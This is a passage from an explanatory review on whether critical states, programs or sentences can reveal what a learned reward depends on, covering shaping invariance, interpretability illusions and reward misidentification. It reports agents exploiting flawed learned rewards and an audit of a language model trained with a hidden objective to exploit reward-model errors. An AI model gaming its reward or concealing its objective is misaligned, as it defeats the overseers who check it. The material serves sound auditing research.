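The researchers measured the quality of the reward the robot learned afterwards, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test trajectories. Quality improved by 0.021 after the spoken explanation, but fell by 0.016 after the demonstration of the movement and by 0.018 with no guidance. These changes are small and depend on how the algorithm used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, it could weight them on the assumption that people had attended to the named feature. Without that weighting, the explanation group's score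 fell by 0.017, much like the others. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were not significant. The explanation therefore seems to have helped mainly because the algorithm could use it to interpret what people did.

Naming a feature also doesn't show people how to respond to it. Some participants took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, while others kept the mug as far away as they could. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. Five people liked the explanation best, five liked seeing the movement, and two preferred no guidance. Several of those who chose the movement said it gave them something concrete to correct, which is another reason to combine words with samples.

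In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), another 12 people compared pairs of simulated movements instead of giving demonstrations. Naming the uncertain feature before each set of comparisons led to a significantly better learned reward after ten answers (p < 0.001). Participants also found the questions easier to answer and the task less demanding, but they did not significantly prefer the explanations.

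Directing people's attention to one feature may lead them to stop weighing it against the others. In simulations where only one feature had been neglected, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the simulated people ignored the other features. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

Both studies measured how well the robot learned a reward from people. The follow-up asked participants whether they understood why the robot asked its questions, but not what they thought the robot's reward was.

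## What critical states can and cannot reveal about a reward

Suppose someone looks at the ten critical states of a learned reward, finds nothing wrong and decides to trust it. That decision rests on four premises:

1. The reward depends on the selected states.
2. The viewer can see what in those states the reward responds to.
3. The viewer can infer from them how the reward treats other states.
4. The recordings that supplied the states include the situations where the reward goes wrong.

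Trusting the reward requires all four, but rejecting it doesn't. Zhang and Kashima saw that their BeamRider model gave screen flicker a large weight, which was a fault regardless of what the rest of the game looked like. Critical states are therefore more useful for rejecting a reward than for accepting one.

### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

The design of Zhang and Kashima's model gives the first premise some support, since a state with no weight gets no reward. The top of the ranking is less secure, because rescaling the codes can change it. Other measures avoid that problem, but some of them respond to changes in the reward that don't affect what an agent should do.

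Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified two such changes. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. The other is potential-based shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted rise in potential to the reward of every step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory, the additions cancel except at the first and last states. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change can make a different policy optimal in some environment.

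Giving the merging car its 10 points in stages is a case of shaping. Suppose it gets 6 points for finding a gap, 3 for matching its speed to the traffic and 1 for completing the merge. Finding the gap then has the largest reward, whereas under the original reward, which gives all 10 points at the end, completing the merge does. The decision gaps are the same under both rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that this holds for shaping with any potential.

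The late penalty for losing a ship in BeamRider also amounts to shaping. Without discounting, a potential of 1.8 in the few frames between the hit and the change in the lives counter would cancel the penalty at the hit and impose it after those frames.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is also shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. With γ = 0.9, adding 2 to every reward corresponds to a potential of −20. This isn't true if the task can end, because the potential of a final state has to be zero.

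The table shows whether each measure still selects the same states after a change. The first three rows follow from Skalse and colleagues' results, assuming exact action values and a fixed bonus for randomness. The other rows follow from the definitions.

| How the states are chosen | Rewards × 10 | Constant added, endless task | Shaping | Any other change that keeps the same actions best here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
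| Decision gap above a fixed threshold | Can change | Same | Same | Can change |
| Largest 10% of decision gaps | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Low policy entropy | Can change | Same | Same | Can change |
| Largest absolute rewards | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Largest learned weights | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Choices that rule out other rewards | Same | Same | Same | Same |

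On the white-and-grey grid, for example, changing the reward for a grey cell from −20 to −6 belongs in the last column.

### Behaviour or accident

The choices in the table's last row survive every change because they depend only on what the demonstrator did and on the features. Someone could select them without looking at the reward network, so they can't show which of the consistent rewards the network learned. Any other measure that survived every change would have the same limitation. Skalse and colleagues prove that the best actions in every state determine the reward up to exactly those changes that keep the same actions best, so a measure unaffected by all such changes can depend only on those actions.

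The other measures can distinguish between two rewards that produce the same behaviour, but the difference they detect may come from the network's random starting point, the strength of a penalty or when training stopped.

One reply is that an accident of training is still part of the reward someone plans to use. Nobody wanted BeamRider's reward to depend on flicker, but a person checking that network needs to know that it does. Such an accident misleads viewers only if they take it as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

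Scaling and shaping never change the best policy in any environment, so a selection loses little by ignoring them. The changes in the last column can matter as soon as the environment changes, as they did at the new junction with 8 white cells. A good selection would therefore stay the same under the changes in the first three columns but not under those in the last. Only selecting the largest 10% of decision gaps meets this standard, but it needs a trained agent.

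Better data can also reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues consider comparisons between fragments of any length, including an empty fragment with a return of zero. If people prefer a particular step to the empty fragment 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that step a reward of ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Unlimited comparisons of this kind would determine the reward of every step except impossible ones. This result depends on people making mistakes at exactly the rate the formula predicts, because the size of a difference is inferred from the error rate. If people made no mistakes, their comparisons would show only which fragment was better.

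### Patterns in the top examples

The flicker shows that viewers can sometimes see what a reward responds to, as the second premise requires. But people find convincing patterns in top-ranked examples even when the ranking means very little.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the neurons of BERT, a language model from 2018, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model and listed the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron. They made the same kind of list for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, and added sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns without knowing whether a set was top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets.

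The annotators found fewer patterns in the random sets, so the patterns they found in the other sets were real. Because BERT places similar sentences close together, the ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Their resemblance therefore doesn't show that the direction represents anything.

Zhang and Kashima's encoder may group similar frames together, so the highest-ranked frames could look like a meaningful group even if the weights were arbitrary. A simple control would be to rank the frames by a random direction in the encoder's code, mix the top frames from that ranking with the real top frames, and ask people which look critical.

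Unlike a neuron inside BERT, which may have no single meaning, a reward is the network's output, and an agent will seek out whatever scores highly. The top frames are therefore important to the agent by definition, but it is still uncertain which of their properties produced the high scores.

### From ten states to all the others

Brown, Schneider and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, the rewards of k states determine it completely, provided that no state's features are a weighted sum of the others'. On the white-and-grey grid, one cell of each colour would be enough. Ten frames of exploding ships would be much less informative, because their features are nearly the same. For a neural network that takes in raw images, no such number of states is known in advance.

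Bolukbasi and colleagues show that a guess based on one collection of text can generalise badly. In questions from the website Quora, one neuron responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to historical events with dates, and in novels, to characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. On average, the neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. A person who saw only the Quora questions would have had a clear and consistent explanation that failed on the other collections.

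*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses this problem. It argues that a pattern is more meaningful if the top examples come from several kinds of text, but concedes that the illusion can still occur if they all come from one kind. For a game, the equivalent would be to select critical states separately from different levels and from players of different skill, then check whether the same explanation fits each set.

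Another remedy is to show examples that don't fit. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) adds "criticisms" to a set of typical examples. These are cases that the typical examples represent poorly. Critical states are extreme rather than typical, so the method needs adapting. After seeing the critical states, the viewer could write down a guess such as "the model penalises losing a ship". A search would then look for frames where a ship explodes without a penalty, and for penalised frames where nothing explodes. The second group might include frames that show only flicker.

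This would also help viewers who copy from the most similar case instead of inferring a goal, because they would see that similar frames can have very different rewards.

### Situations missing from the recordings

Recorded states, however they are chosen, cannot show how the reward scores situations outside the recordings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites an example from the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can mistake running to the right for the goal. Every critical state from such recordings would fit both reaching the coin and running to the right.

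Skalse and colleagues show more generally that recordings of an optimal demonstrator barely constrain the reward in states the demonstrator never visits. The only restriction is that the steps leading there may need a reward low enough to make the detour unattractive. If an optimal driver never uses the hard shoulder, the recordings are consistent with a reward of 100 points for every second spent on it, as long as the penalty for steering onto it is large enough to cancel the gain.

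Real demonstrators make mistakes, which helps because someone who occasionally takes every possible action will eventually visit every reachable state. But a finite set of recordings may contain none of the rare mistakes that would be most informative.

A familiar situation can also become uninformative if the environment changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, and the reward depends on the outcome. Demonstrations constrain only the average reward, so rewards of 4 and 4 fit them as well as 104 and −96 do. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the average is still 4 under the first pair but 84 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that, for this kind of reward, the average could take almost any value wherever the odds have changed. Zhang and Kashima's reward avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on the current state.

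### Accurate rewards with the wrong cause

Preferences can include bad trajectories, so they should cover more situations than expert demonstrations do. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that this may not be enough. They added random actions to expert behaviour to get trajectories of varying quality, labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward, and trained a reward network for each of three simulated robot tasks. They then trained agents on the learned rewards and on the true ones:

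| Task | Accuracy on unseen preferences | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the failing agents got higher returns under the learned reward than the agents trained on the true reward did (277 versus 124 for feeding), so poor training doesn't explain the failures.

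The feeding reward depended on how far the spoon was in front of the mouth, with positions behind the mouth counted as negative distances. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, where a smaller value means the spoon is closer. But the value keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the reward favoured moving the spoon behind the person's head.

Critical states from the recordings would probably not have revealed this. The most important states would show food reaching the mouth or falling off the spoon, and the learned reward ranked those states correctly. A gradient would have been more useful because it would have shown that the reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth. Tien and colleagues used gradient saliency maps to find such causes.

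The reaching task is harder still. Instead of moving to the target, the agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the recordings, high speed coincided with high reward slightly more often than not, so the network learned a small bonus for speed. The bonus was negligible at recorded speeds but became large when the agent spun much faster than anything in the recordings. A measure of importance based on recorded states would therefore rank speed low, even though the agent exploited it.

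A better approach is to train an agent on the learned reward and show the states it visits where that reward is highest. The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head would then appear immediately. This also solves the earlier problem of telling a faulty reward from a badly trained agent, because the reward is at fault if bad behaviour earns a higher learned return than good behaviour. The method takes more work, and with a physical robot the agent would have to be trained in simulation first.

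Other checks that use only recorded states have the same weakness. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preference labels, the learned rewards were closer to the true reward on the training states than rewards learned from clean labels, but further from it on the states that the trained agents visited. Comparing the rewards only on the training states would therefore have led to choosing the worse ones.

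Tien and colleagues hid the pieces of food from the reward network, and the resulting agent moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% in the same experiment when the network received all the information. A picture of a selected state would still have shown the food, and a viewer might have assumed that the reward depended on it. An explanation should therefore show only what the network receives, or clearly mark anything it doesn't.

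### Planting a flaw to see who finds it

The most direct test of the argument is to build a reward with a known flaw and ask people to find it. Mahmud and colleagues planted misleading coincidences in their training data, but their testers were almost certainly simulated.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The flaw was in the model's objective rather than in a learned reward, and the successful teams used several tools, so the result doesn't show how useful selected examples are on their own.

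A similar test for critical states could train one BeamRider reward normally and another on recordings in which a harmless marker appears whenever an enemy dies. People would see states chosen by weight, by decision gap or at random, then try to identify the faulty reward and explain what is wrong with it. Including the normally trained reward is important because people who always suspect a fault would otherwise seem to do well.

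### Explanations that state a rule

Some recent methods avoid the problem of generalising from samples by stating a rule. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward function itself as a Python program. The model drafts several programs from expert recordings, and each gets a score for how well it separates expert states from states reached by random behaviour. The model then revises the better programs using the states they misclassified, and the cycle repeats. If necessary, an agent trains with the best program as its reward, and the states it reaches become new examples of what not to reward.

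In a set of simple grid-world tasks, eight expert recordings per task were enough to produce programs that always scored unseen expert states above the others. Agents trained on a single program for all the tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. But separating the states perfectly didn't guarantee a good reward. In a task that required opening the door that matched a key, agents succeeded 35% of the time with the program and 79% with the true reward.

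The first premise holds here because the program is the reward. A reader can also check situations that no recording contains. In a task with two doors, some programs ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. Expert recordings would always show the right order, so critical states taken from them would look correct, but a reader of the program who knew the task could notice the missing condition. The program for setting a phone timer has a similar gap. It sets the target to 60 seconds if the instruction contains no digits, so it would treat "five minutes" as one minute.

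Readable code can still be uninformative. The program for Hopper, the one-legged robot, rewards negative values of two numbered inputs and positive values of another. According to its comments, expert states usually have those signs. A reader can calculate any state's reward but learns only how experts differ from the learner, not what the robot is supposed to do. Sapora and colleagues also acknowledge that code is poorly suited to images, which rules out games like BeamRider for now. GRACE replaces an unreadable reward network, so it can't explain one already in use.

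*RewardExplainer* explains existing networks in sentences, which it tests by rewriting answers. Most of its explanations failed at least one of those tests, even after training on the results, but they allowed correct predictions of which answer the model scored higher in 82–92% of cases. This is possible because an explanation can support a correct prediction by describing anything more common in the higher-scoring answer, even a feature that had no effect on the score. Predicting the reward on familiar examples is therefore weak evidence of knowing what it depends on.

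The method also identified six suspected biases in one reward model, including preferences for padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. The researchers added these features to rejected answers and trained the model further on the rewritten answers. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 6 points of the improvement came from the extra training and about 2.5 from targeting the biases.

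The three kinds of explanation allow different checks:

| Explanation | What someone can check it against | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical states | Predicted preferences with the states masked, and the rankings from repeated training | Features that always occur together, and situations missing from the recordings |
| A program (GRACE) | The code itself, unseen expert and non-expert states, and the behaviour of an agent trained on it | The meaning of unnamed inputs, and mistakes in long code |
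| A sentence (*RewardExplainer*) | The reward model's scores for rewritten answers | Side effects of the rewriting, and biases that no sentence describes |

Someone who views critical states can test their explanation of the reward by writing down the rule they inferred and checking how well it predicts the rewards of new states. Some of the new states should come from an agent trained on the reward, because a rule that favours spoons near the mouth would fit the faulty feeding reward almost perfectly if it were tested only on the recordings.
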